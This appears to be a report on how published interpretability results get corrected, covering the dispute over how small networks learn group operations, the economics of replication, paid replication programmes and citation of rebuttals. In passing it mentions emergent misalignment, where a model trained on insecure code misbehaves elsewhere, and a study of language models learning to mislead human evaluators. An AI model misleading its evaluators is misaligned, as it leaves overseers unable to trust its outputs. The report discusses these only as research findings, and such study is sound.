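# Credit, incentives and venues for correcting published interpretability results

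## What counts as a correction to an interpretability result

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what information the parts of a neural network carry and how those parts combine to produce an answer. Nobody specifies these mechanisms in advance. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then try to work out what it has learned. They publish their findings in conference papers, company blogs and forum posts, and other researchers build on them. Some findings turn out to be wrong, or to apply less broadly than the original researchers thought. Discovering this often requires redoing much of the original work. How many people try plausibly depends on what they would gain and where they could publish.

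### What an interpretability claim looks like

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into an output. Most interpretability claims concern what some of those numbers mean or do.

A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A saliency map that highlighted the fingers but not the fish would be evidence that a model does this.

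A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations at a given layer to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training data, the researchers conclude that the network encodes tense at that layer.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out one behaviour. In the standard example, induction, "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text, and when "Ada" appears again, the language model predicts "Lovelace". The proposed circuit is the few components that find the earlier "Ada" and copy what followed it.

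Researchers train small networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to represent a model's activations using only a few features at a time. Someone then reads the texts that activate a feature and labels it by what they have in common, such as words beginning with S.

Interpretability results are easy to get wrong, mainly because there are seldom known correct answers to check them against. One can test a cat detector on labelled photographs, but no such labels exist for what a neuron does. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information in the activations that the network never uses.

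Interventions help with that last problem, and bring their own. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and on a corrupted one ("The Colosseum is in"), then repeats the corrupted run with the activation of one component $k$ copied over from the clean run. If $F$ measures how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", the score for that component is

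$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run, patched at } k) - F(\text{corrupted run}).$$

A large score suggests that $k$ helps to produce the answer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such scores can mislead. The corrupted prompt can produce spurious scores by pushing the activations into states that never occur in ordinary use. Measuring $F$ in probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores a network gives to each possible answer) can change which components rank as most important. To establish that a set of high-scoring components is a well-defined circuit, one must also check that removing any of them makes the set a worse match for the whole model. The paper also cites theoretical work by Méloux and colleagues, who argue that several circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. If that is right, some behaviours have no unique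 correct circuit, which makes it harder to call a published circuit wrong.

### Correction, and its kinds

In this report, an original claim is a published interpretability result that a later work tests or disputes. A correction is any public work showing that an original claim is false, overstated, misexplained or narrower than stated. A private email to the authors doesn't count because it isn't public, and a conference remark that nobody could reproduce the result doesn't count because it asserts a problem without showing it.

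Different kinds of error take different work to demonstrate. A replication repeats a study, with the authors' code or on new models or data, and fails if the result does not recur. A reimplementation takes more work because the replicator writes the code from scratch, but it can expose bugs that rerunning the original code would not. Suppose a patching script copies activations into layer 5 instead of layer 6, which the paper specifies. Everyone who reruns the script will get the published number, and only someone who writes their own will notice the error.

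Sometimes the code is correct but the authors left out a control. The usual control in this field is to run the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and check whether the output still looks meaningful. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps in 2018. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to SAEs and found that their output still looked interpretable.

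A result can also hold only in a narrow setting. Lan and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion", from Friedman and colleagues (2024), for an explanation that looks plausible but fails on broader data. The S-words feature could have a version of this problem. It may fail to activate on some words beginning with S because a more specific feature activates on them instead, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The label would then be partly right, but it would cover more words than the feature does.

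A correction can also leave the measurement intact but show that the explanation for it is wrong. This kind is probably the most awkward to classify, since nothing in the original results section needs to change.

Erratum, retraction and self-correction, unlike the other terms, describe who publishes a correction and in what form. An erratum is a notice attached to a published paper that fixes an error and leaves the paper in place; a retraction withdraws the paper. It is hard to name a prominent interpretability paper that has had either. Authors can post a revised preprint instead, but readers of the old version may never find out. A self-correction is a correction, in any form, by someone who made the original claim. Some are very informal. For example, Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 social-media post in which Lucy Farnik, one of Heap's co-authors, said of "our recent paper" that another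 researcher's take was likely true. The post is closer to an acknowledgement than a correction, but a reader who saw it would have read the paper differently.

### A hard case: how small networks learn group operations

A dispute that spanned three conference papers between 2023 and 2025 includes both failed replication and misexplanation. The networks are tiny and the task has a complete mathematical description, so this should be an easy case for the definition of a correction.

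The task comes from group theory. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, which form a group called $S_5$. Doing two reorderings in a row is equivalent to doing a single one of the 120. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and must name the combined one, $ab$. It has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which add up their inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

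Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) claimed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks combine group elements by multiplying matrices. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ of a group so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which results when $c = ab$, so the right answer scores highest.

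They offered four lines of evidence from one main model. Its output scores followed the predicted traces, with two representations, "sign" and "standard", accounting for 84.8% of the variance. Its input and output tables used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as those two representations need. In the hidden layer, 88% of the variance of the main cluster of neurons lay in directions that the account predicted, although the product $\rho(ab)$ itself made up only 11.3%. When they deleted the directions belonging to the standard representation's product, the model's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. They then studied networks of two architectures, trained on seven groups, and concluded that all of them used the algorithm. The paper was published at ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference.

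Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and task but reached a different explanation, one that involves no matrices except in a trivial case. It uses cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that send object 1 to position 5. They found that a typical neuron adds two numbers, one that depends only on which coset $a$ belongs to and one that depends only on which coset $b$ belongs to. The two cancel exactly when $ab$ sends 1 to 5, so if the neuron fires, $ab$ does not send 1 to 5. There are 25 such pairs of object and position, and enough neurons of this kind can identify the answer by elimination.

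They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. Over 99.2% of the neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, and most were almost perfectly concentrated. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it perfect, as the cancellation explanation predicts. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should sharpen a coset detector. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell by a factor of millions, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

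Then they went through the earlier evidence item by item, which is what makes the paper such a useful specimen. On the deletions they broadly agreed. They could find no sign of the look-up table, or of matrix multiplication, except for the "sign" representation, where the matrix is just the number 1 or −1. The match between output scores and traces they did find, but they explained it differently: the network in effect counts how many cosets $ab$ and $c$ share, and they proved that this count correlates with the trace. That makes two failed replications and one true result with a wrong explanation, all in a paper that ICML accepted in 2024. (Their conclusion is a little careless here. It describes the coset account as consistent with all the evidence in the earlier paper, some of which they had just reported being unable to find.)

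Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each of a neuron's weights is the position of a permuted point along a single direction. This explains why the weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. It also explains why they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had noticed, since all permutations that send a given point to the same place produce the same weight. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties must have this form. Each earlier paper had therefore given half of the description of one set of weights in one neuron.

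Neither earlier account explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box. The coset account allowed many settings of the weights, including bad ones, and did not explain why a network should settle on a good one. The new account also resolved a puzzle from 2023 about why networks learn the standard representation so much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest set of points for the standard representation has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has ten members and needs 100.

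To test this, they turned explanations into programs. Given a network and an explanation of it, the program computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach, and it must run faster than trying every input. A good explanation should yield a high guarantee quickly. Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, their own explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4% in about a third of the time that brute force took. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero every time.

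Wu and colleagues did not treat that zero as strong evidence against the coset explanation. They wrote that their translation of the coset idea into a program may have been needlessly pessimistic, and that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. I think their result about the deliberate breakages is more telling and ought to worry other interpretability researchers. They repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results came out in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues published at ICLR, another of the large conferences, in 2025, and claimed to understand about half the networks they had examined.

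Who corrected whom has to be settled claim by claim, not paper by paper. Stander and colleagues corrected Chughtai and colleagues on the look-up table, the multiplication and the reason for the match with the traces. Wu and colleagues corrected both for overstatement (the word "completely" appears in both abstracts). They also reversed part of the earlier correction: Stander and colleagues had treated the concentration on single representations as a by-product of cosets, but Wu and colleagues showed that cosets alone do not produce it. A correction is itself a claim that can later be corrected, and this round may not be the last. In a Fields Institute talk abstract, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, the researchers report that the seemingly conflicting circuits all implement one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder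 Theorem, a classical result on recovering a number from its remainders.

Lan and colleagues open their paper with this dispute and describe the two earlier studies as partly correct but "incomparable" because of their methods. That seems too pessimistic. Both studies used the same architecture and task, and a third team, Wu and colleagues, compared the two accounts in a single notation and proved how they relate. This comparison had been possible all along, but nobody made it until twenty months after the first preprint.

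The dispute also appears to have been friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. In 2025 Chughtai, Nanda and Stella Biderman, a co-author of the coset paper, all signed the review led by Sharkey. This is only one anecdote about credit, and probably a favorable one. Each of the later teams also offered a new theory along with its correction, so we can't tell from this case how reviewers would have received a failure to replicate on its own.

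### Sound, fragile and misleading papers

Stander and colleagues could ask the original author questions, which many replicators cannot do. In *zroe1's shortform* on LessWrong, Zephaniah Roe complained that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received AI safety papers. He said that one popular paper was mostly false and that its good numbers depended on a very specific evaluation setup. He did not name the paper, saying that it would be in bad taste to do so without a detailed explanation, so he had not yet corrected anything by the definition above.

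Another commenter asked whether he had emailed the authors, and sorted papers into three groups. Some are sound. Others are fragile, meaning that the result is basically real, but reproducing it takes know-how the authors never wrote down, or a subtle bug can easily destroy the effect. The rest are misleading, either false or true only in a very narrow setting that the authors did not disclose. The commenter favoured more replication but worried that replicators would mistake fragile papers for misleading ones.

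The worry is reasonable, because the two look the same to a replicator, who fails to reproduce the number in either case. Someone who tries to reproduce a patching result with a different style of corrupted prompt may get nothing, and the fault could lie with the claim, the paper's thin description of its prompts, or the replicator's own code. Publishing "this is false" when the fault lies with the description or the code blames the authors for an error they did not make, and may scare others away from a real effect. It is still fair to criticize the thin description, but that is a different and much smaller charge.

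Roe admitted that he had not written to the authors, and he mostly accepted the point. His one reservation, which seems right, was that a fragile paper becomes a misleading one quite quickly, depending on what its authors claimed. If they present a method as generally effective but it works only with their random seed and their way of counting successes, reproducing the number with their help does not support the general claim. Another commenter made the converse point about a safety paper he had worked on, whose result does not appear in every model but whose authors never said that it would. A corrector therefore needs to test the claim as broadly as its authors stated it. Emailing them first takes little time and prevents many unfair corrections.

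### Credit and venue

Credit means what a researcher gains from a piece of work: citations, acceptance at conferences, reputation, jobs and funding. Researchers often gain some of these without the others. A forum post that refutes a famous result, for example, may greatly improve its author's reputation without adding to their citation count. Lan and colleagues, who want a platform for continuous reviewing, write that checking other people's papers brings little prestige and few career benefits compared with publishing new ones. They argue this from how the incentives look to people in the field and did not measure it.

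A venue is the outlet where a correction appears. Informal venues include forum posts and comments, social media and company blogs. In reproducibility challenges, people repeat published studies and report the results, and some conferences have a track for blog posts. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference. Many are non-archival, meaning they leave no permanent proceedings and authors may submit the same work elsewhere. The main track is the ordinary, archival paper track of a large conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. All three papers on group operations appeared in the proceedings of such conferences.

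Uptake and correction lag also depend on the venue. Uptake is the extent to which later work takes account of a correction. Correction lag is the time from an original claim to its public correction, and it varies with what counts as public. The lag between the first preprint on group operations and the coset preprint was ten months, from February to December 2023, but it was a year if measured between the papers' appearances at successive ICML conferences.

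## What a correction costs its author and what it pays

The complaint that checking other people's work goes unrewarded is much older than interpretability, and it rests on four premises. Scientists credit a result to whoever gets it first. Checking a result takes time that the checker could have spent trying to get a new result first. If the result holds up, the checker gains almost nothing. If it doesn't, most of the benefit goes to other people, who can stop building on it. Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect researchers to check less than they would collectively like.

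Most of the evidence on the effort and rewards of correcting interpretability results is testimony from researchers, who describe on forums what they checked, how long it took and what came of it. Nobody seems to have measured the hours or the rewards systematically, and much of the testimony is about AI safety papers in general, not just interpretability papers.

### The premises and the objections to them

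Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, described what is now called the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever publishes it first. People who publish later get little credit, however careful they were. The rule is useful because it encourages prompt publication and discourages several groups from doing the same work, but it also discourages replication, which repeats work deliberately. It also gives researchers a reason to rush, because a competitor might publish while they spend a week running one more control. The rule may therefore cause some errors while also discouraging people from looking for them.

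The priority rule can reward a correction that also contributes something new. In the dispute over group operations, it favoured both of the later teams because each had a new theory to offer. But the rule gives no credit for simply finding that a result does or doesn't recur. This gives a corrector a reason to attach a new theory to the correction, which may take months and which many errors, such as a script that patches the wrong layer, don't call for.

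The claim that checking takes scarce time is the easiest to dispute, at least for papers that come with code. One researcher took three hours to replicate parts of a paper on the day it came out. The paper was about subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated training data. Roe, whose complaint about failed replications appeared in the previous section, partly agrees. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, his plan for a replication team, he writes that reproducing the figures of a paper with released code should be trivial, "we would hope". But he also wants his team to do slower work. They would write the experiment from scratch as the paper describes it, then check whether the claims survive a statistical test, whether the effect appears in more than one family of models, whether it was compared with a properly implemented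 baseline, and whether the code contains limitations that the paper leaves out.

The researcher who did the three-hour replication also did a confirmation that went unrewarded. A well-known paper had reported emergent misalignment, meaning that a model trained on insecure code starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researcher replicated it, then removed every training example that used one particular unsafe command and found that the effect didn't depend on them. This was a useful robustness check, but the researcher put it in a Twitter comment and didn't publicize it. Anyone who later wondered about those examples would probably have had to run the test again.

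Roe argues that confirmations are informative. Researchers can't assume that a published result will hold, so learning that one does helps them decide what to build on. That seems right, but the premise was about what the checker gets for a confirmation, not its value to readers.

Some people who commented on Roe's plan disputed the last premise, that the benefit goes mostly to others. One pointed out that AI companies have good reason to test a safety technique before they adopt it, and guessed that the same holds for important interpretability results when several companies have a team working on the subject. In those cases the checker benefits directly. Roe doubted that companies do this often, and added that if they do, they aren't publishing what they find. His second point is stronger. A company that privately discovers that a method fails benefits from the check by no longer using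 the method, but it publishes no correction, so everyone else carries on with the error.

The same commenter suggested that any result important enough will attract critics without special encouragement, and mentioned a widely cited graph by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Roe replied that by the time a result is that prominent, a lot of other research already depends on it.

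Another commenter asked for an example from the past five years of a fairly important safety paper that went unquestioned for too long, where an early replication would have saved real effort. Roe offered a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors later conceded that their first write-up had misled readers. He said other examples were hard to fit into a comment because the problem is usually an incomplete account rather than a plain falsehood. "Underpaid" can mean that a correction earns less credit per hour than original work, or that it earns less credit than its value to the field warrants. The testimony supports the first claim. Supporting the second would require an estimate of how much work researchers wasted on uncorrected claims, and a single example from outside interpretability is weak evidence of that.

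### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the premises interact. Suppose that an original project takes a researcher 300 hours, that a good conference accepts it with probability 0.3, and that acceptance is worth 100 credits, in arbitrary units. On average the project pays

$$\frac{0.3 \times 100}{300} = 0.1 \text{ credits an hour.}$$

The researcher could instead spend 25 hours carefully checking a published circuit. She has a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw. If she finds one, she spends another 150 hours confirming it, writing to the authors and preparing a paper, which again has a 0.3 chance of acceptance. If she doesn't, she stops and earns nothing.

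The expected time is $25 + 0.2 \times 150 = 55$ hours. If an accepted correction is worth $V$ credits, the expected reward is $0.2 \times 0.3 \times V = 0.06V$. Checking earns as much credit per hour as original work when $0.06V/55 = 0.1$, so $V$ must be about 92, almost as much credit as a new discovery brings. With a 0.5 chance of a flaw, the expected time rises to 100 hours, but the expected reward rises faster, to $0.15V$, so $V$ need only be about 67.

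The general formula is

$$V = \frac{r}{a}\left(w + \frac{c}{p}\right),$$

where $r$ is what the researcher could earn per hour elsewhere, $a$ is the chance of acceptance, $w$ is the time needed to write up a flaw, $c$ is the time needed for one check and $p$ is the chance that a check finds a flaw. The term $c/p$ is the checking time behind each flaw, including all the checks that found nothing. At $p = 0.2$ it comes to 125 hours, most of them spent on papers that turned out to be fine.

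| Chance of a flaw | Hours behind each correction submitted | Credit an accepted correction must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 650 | 217 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 275 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 67 |

This explains why people who check papers in their own time pick famous or suspicious ones. Correcting a famous paper is more valuable, so it can justify the hours even if a flaw is unlikely, and a suspicious paper has a high $p$. A moderately influential paper that looks fine has neither advantage, so a sensible checker leaves it alone. One commenter on Roe's plan wondered whether many important papers are not quite famous enough to attract critics.

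It also means that failure rates among checked papers are hard to interpret. If people mostly check papers they already distrust, the share that fails will overstate the share of bad papers in the field. Roe, who is aware of this problem, compares a search for bad papers to a search for haunted houses, in which the investigators are sure to come back with a convincing story, and he has considered letting the community vote on what to replicate. Four of his five criteria for choosing papers nonetheless correspond closely to terms in the formula. A paper's influence on how people talk about AI safety and the amount of research that depends on it both raise the value of a correction, the apparent chance that the result won't replicate is $p$, and the time and money the work would take is $c$. The fifth criterion is recency. Choosing papers that seem likely to fail is reasonable if the aim is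 to find as many errors as possible per dollar, but the resulting failure rate doesn't measure how reliable the literature is.

Making checks easier lowers the break-even value of a correction only up to a point. Even if AI agents reduced $c$ to zero, that value would still be 50 credits, because someone has to establish the flaw and write it up. Giving a little credit for confirmations would lower it a lot, because under these assumptions four in five checks end in a confirmation. If a confirmation earned just 2 credits, a fiftieth of the value of an original paper, the break-even value would fall from 92 to 65.

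The example assumes that conferences accept corrections as readily as original papers. If the chance of acceptance were half as high, a correction would need to be worth 183 credits to break even. The example includes no penalty for annoying the authors, who may later review the checker's papers or job applications. It also assumes the checker is an established researcher. A student whose own projects would earn 0.03 credits an hour would need only 28 credits from a correction, which may partly explain why students do so much replication.

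### What people have reported spending and earning

Joseph Miller's work on circuits is the best-documented interpretability case. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually disable everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's performance remains, a score called faithfulness. They can set a component's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a different prompt, and they can disable whole components or only particular connections between them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reimplemented earlier circuit experiments, varied these choices, and found that the scores were highly sensitive to changes that look insignificant. A published faithfulness score therefore depends on the researchers' choice of test as well as on the circuit. The circuits may still be right, but the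 scores are weaker evidence for them than readers had supposed.

Miller later responded to a question on LessWrong about why AI safety has so few replications. In his experience, many AI safety papers have important bugs and poor design choices that mostly go unnoticed, but reimplementing someone else's experiments exactly is very time-consuming and often not much rewarded. He did it mainly because he needed the implementations for a software library he was building.

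In the worked example's terms, the library covered much of $c$. NNsight, a tool for running experiments on the insides of models, seems to do the same for its developers, who are writing tutorials that replicate recent interpretability papers. Each replication also demonstrates the tool. Toolmakers may be a better source of replications than volunteers, because their reward doesn't depend on the result. But a tutorial in which the published effect fails to appear is a poor advertisement, so toolmakers will prefer papers whose results replicate.

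Estimates of how long it takes to check a paper vary widely. In his original thread, Roe thought that a junior researcher could find out how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that about $200,000 a year would let a small early-career team check most of the important safety papers. Someone replied that he and his colleagues had done this with a paper on language models that learn to mislead human evaluators, and that it had taken far longer. Roe answered that his figure covered setting up the experiments and getting a sense of how robust the findings were. Writing up the results, corresponding with the authors and checking facts would take more time.

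The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers only the check and the higher one includes the write-up. But a public correction needs the write-up too, so a team that allowed 25 hours a paper would run out of time well before it had published much. Roe estimated that a fair public account of the paper he had complained about would take around ten more hours. That looks optimistic, since his organization later reported that writing up a replication can take longer than the engineering.

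A forum member offered Roe $500 to do it anyway. Half would be for a good-faith attempt, and the other half would be due if a third party judged that the paper had failed to replicate. A failed replication would earn $50 an hour if the work took 10 hours, but less than $3 an hour if it took 175, as in the worked example. Roe, who described himself as a college student with barely any spending money, gave an 85% chance that he would take up the offer over his winter break. He asked only that the judge publish the reasoning with the verdict, so that the outcome could be more nuanced than right or wrong.

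Paying half the money for any honest replication and the other half only if the paper fails is sensible, because replicators who confirm a result still get paid. It also gives replicators a financial interest in failure, because their payment doubles if the paper fails. The independent judge is there to prevent abuse, but can't easily detect that a replicator gave up on a fragile result a little too soon.

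Offers to fund an organization were far larger. One commenter said he would probably donate at least $100,000 that year to a group devoted to replicating important safety papers, if its people were competent. Another, who helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, was confident that such a group could easily raise money there and said he would allocate at least $50,000 himself. Both offers were conditional and made in forum comments, so they show interest more than committed money. A third commenter had once planned to do similar work as a non-profit but started a company instead because he expected too little funding. He may have been wrong, or donors may have become interested only when someone credible asked them.

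### Paid replication

Roe's plan led to Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers and ran a fellowship at the University of Chicago in the summer of 2026. People had suggested that he post bounties or leave replication to the community. He answered that the incentives were lacking, and that even a minimal replication could need thousands of dollars of computing time, which makes ambitious bounties difficult to manage. Fellows work in person instead. If they can't reproduce a result, they should contact the authors and try to isolate the reason. If they still can't find it, they report what they did and say that they don't know why it didn't work. If the authors still disagree, the group attaches their comment to its report.

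At least two of the fellowship's replications concern interpretability. Both largely confirmed the original.

The more substantial one, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, repeats an experiment that Lindsey published in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude models. The model is told to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. To find a direction in the activations that represents the word, the experimenter prompts the model to talk about it, records the activations just before the model answers, and subtracts the average for all the other words. The experimenter then measures how closely the activations point in that direction as the model writes the sentence. Lindsey found that the word was more strongly present when the model was told to think about it.

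The fellows found the effect in all 14 openly available models they tested, which came from three families and ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They also used a more demanding baseline than Lindsey, who had compared the signal with zero. They compared it with the range they obtained for words unrelated to the prompt. One family, Gemma 3, has a few activations so large that they dominate the rest, and its results were very noisy until the fellows subtracted the average activation. A replicator who tried only Gemma and didn't know about this step could easily have announced a failure. One of Roe's critics had worried that people would mistake fragile results for misleading ones in this way.

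The fellows also questioned the explanation for the effect. Since it appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and shows no clear trend with size, they think it probably doesn't involve metacognition, meaning awareness of one's own thoughts. They prefer a simpler mechanism that Lindsey had already suggested as a possibility, in which the instruction marks the coming text as worth attention and later parts of the network respond to the mark. The evidence for this is weak. With only a few models per family, they couldn't rule out a trend, and small models might produce the effect in a different way from large ones. They acknowledge that confirming the mechanism would require analysing the attention circuits. So the replication broadens the original measurement and offers a reason to doubt one interpretation of it, but it isn't yet a correction.

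The other replication concerns a paper in which Stevinson and colleagues argued that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly, exploit interference between features. This interference arises from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The fellows reproduced all three main claims in the paper's small artificial networks. Attacks found by trial took almost exactly the direction that the theory predicts. Networks became easier to attack as they represented more features per dimension. Attacks on one network worked better on another when correlations in the training data had led both to arrange their features similarly. The fellows added the finding that features which tend to occur together can merge into one direction when the network is short of dimensions.

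The sizes of the effects did not always match. In one setting with two features per dimension, the paper reported that the network still answered correctly on 87.2% of attacked inputs. Its released code gave 97.0%, and the fellows' own implementation gave 70.5%. The fellows attribute their lower figure to a stronger attack, which starts from several random positions. The paper describes these random starts, but the released code omits them. Anyone who only reran the code would have concluded that the network was even safer than the paper claimed. Finding the discrepancy required a reimplementation, though it is minor because the general trend survives.

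| Original claim | What the fellows did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models represent a word more strongly when told to think about it (Lindsey) | Repeated the test on 14 open models with a stricter baseline | Effect present in all 14; a simpler explanation suggested but not tested |
| Adversarial attacks exploit interference between features (Stevinson and colleagues) | Reimplemented the experiments on small artificial networks | All three main claims held; some effect sizes differed |

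Two confirmations are too few to show how reliable interpretability papers are, particularly since the fellowship didn't choose the papers at random. They do fit Roe's expectation that most replications would find that everything works, apart from a couple of very minor issues. A volunteer in the worked example would have earned nothing for either confirmation. But both sets of fellows also found something new to report, one by adding models and the other by exploring a variation, so confirmations and small original contributions are less distinct than they are in the example.

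Second Look plans to rerun experiments it has already replicated whenever a new model comes out, starting with one part-time undergraduate. Each paper would cost up to $5,000. The group says others don't do this because they have no incentive to and the work is unlikely to become a full publication, so the most sought-after researchers have better things to do.

The Echo Prize pays bounties for replications, an approach Roe rejected. A student picks a result from its list, or proposes another, and submits a replication plan. The organizers comment on the plan, register it and confirm the amount before the work begins. Once the student submits a report with code and data, the organizers accept it or ask for revisions, usually within about a week, and pay on acceptance. No rule makes payment depend on whether the original result held up. That removes the bias in the $500 offer, and registering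 the plan makes it harder for a replicator to keep adjusting the experiment until it gives a more exciting answer.

The organizers reduce the bounty once someone has attempted a result, because they consider a first replication much more informative than a second. This in effect brings the priority rule back into replication. The reduction makes sense after a clean confirmation, but it seems a mistake after a failure, because a second independent attempt is the best way to find out whether the paper or the replicator was at fault. Roe's own principle that a replication is as dubious as the paper it examines supports paying more for the second attempt when the first has failed.

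Max Niederman runs the Echo Prize and provides most of its money. He starts with students because their labor is cheap, which fits the arithmetic above. The prize covers AI safety in general. Neither its rules nor its description mentions a completed replication, so the number completed so far is unknown.

Relying on students also lowers the quality of replications. A researcher who critiques other people's papers in his spare time has worried that the people doing replications are often too credulous to catch bugs, and noted that they are generally very junior. A good undergraduate may well have the patience and programming skill to reimplement an experiment, but it takes experience to notice that the experiment doesn't test what its authors say it tests, and experienced researchers' time is the most valuable.

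### Careers

No study seems to have followed the careers of people who publish corrections in interpretability or in AI safety more broadly. The only evidence is individual cases, and these are biased towards success because people who left the field after a badly received critique are unlikely to post about it.

The cases of Roe and Chughtai are both encouraging. Roe complained in public as a student, and by the summer of 2026 he was supervising fellows at an organization he had founded. But his prospective funders made their offers before he had published a correction of the paper he complained about, so they were responding to a plan to check papers. Being corrected and correcting others evidently didn't ruin Chughtai. After Stander and colleagues disputed his account of group operations, he helped Miller question other people's circuits, and then co-led a large review of the field's open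 problems.

Smaller rewards include contact with other researchers. One participant in Roe's thread regularly tries to run the code of papers he reads, and writes to the authors when he has trouble. He reports that they usually answer within two weeks and are glad of the interest. He says junior authors will go through their files with him line by line in calls that last hours, and mid-career researchers often invite him to help review their current project. For a newcomer, those contacts may be worth more than a workshop paper. However, they come from friendly private inquiries, and authors may be less happy to see the same bug discussed on a forum.

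Some people also seem to hold back criticism, as Nanda evidently worried that Stander and colleagues would. In Roe's thread, one commenter openly accused Anthropic's interpretability team of often over-hyping its research, but wouldn't name an individual researcher whose work he considered worse. Roe says that senior researchers, including Anthropic employees, have told him, mostly in private, that they worry about results not replicating. None of this proves that they fear for their careers, since some may keep quiet out of fairness, as Roe did. But leaving out examples can also weaken a criticism, and one reader told Roe that without them his complaint was indistinguishable from noise.

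In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, Roe tells critics that public criticism is stressful but that reasonable people won't resent it if it is made in good faith. He is probably right about most people. But a junior researcher can't tell which senior colleagues are reasonable, and rejection letters seldom give the real reason. Fear of retaliation can therefore persist even if retaliation is rare, and an outsider would find it very hard to show how common it is.

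Non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to speak badly of a company, may be a more concrete obstacle for employees of interpretability companies. Goodfire, one such company, drew criticism on social media over agreements its employees had signed. Zvi called nondisparagement agreements "highly sus" in *AI #154*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Anthropic had faced a similar controversy earlier. One of its co-founders said the company had routinely put such terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to shares that employees had already earned. He said it was removing them because they conflicted with its mission, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

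Whether a technical correction counts as disparagement would depend on the wording of the agreement. "Our feature labels fail on broader data" is a scientific statement, but it could also drive customers away from a company that sells interpretability tools. A former employee who isn't sure whether the agreement forbids it may decide that a blog post isn't worth the risk. Roe has asked AI safety organizations to state publicly whether they use such agreements, because outsiders can't otherwise know how common they are.

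## Whether corrections are cited as much as the claims they correct

Citations are the easiest kind of credit to count, but comparing a correction's total with the original's isn't enough to show how well correcting people is rewarded. Citation data can answer three separate questions: whether the correction is cited, whether the original loses citations, and whether papers that still cite the original mention the correction. The answers may differ. For example, a correction that persuaded everyone to abandon a topic would end the original's citations but get few of its own, because nobody would still be writing papers on that topic.

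Nearly all the measurements come from other sciences, mostly psychology.

### Citations of the correction itself

Jeannette Banobi and colleagues (2011) studied seven widely cited papers in fisheries ecology and management, along with 24 rebuttals to them. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* reports a total of 2,982 citations for the originals and 323 for the rebuttals. The originals averaged 17 times as many citations a year as the rebuttals.

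In the same data, total citations differ by a factor of about 9, and citations per paper differ by a factor of 32, with 426 for each original and about 13 for each rebuttal. The yearly figure is the fairest of these ratios because rebuttals are always younger than the papers they rebut. However, it still compares rebuttals with papers so prominent that they attracted more than three rebuttals each, and very few papers of any kind would be cited as often as those.

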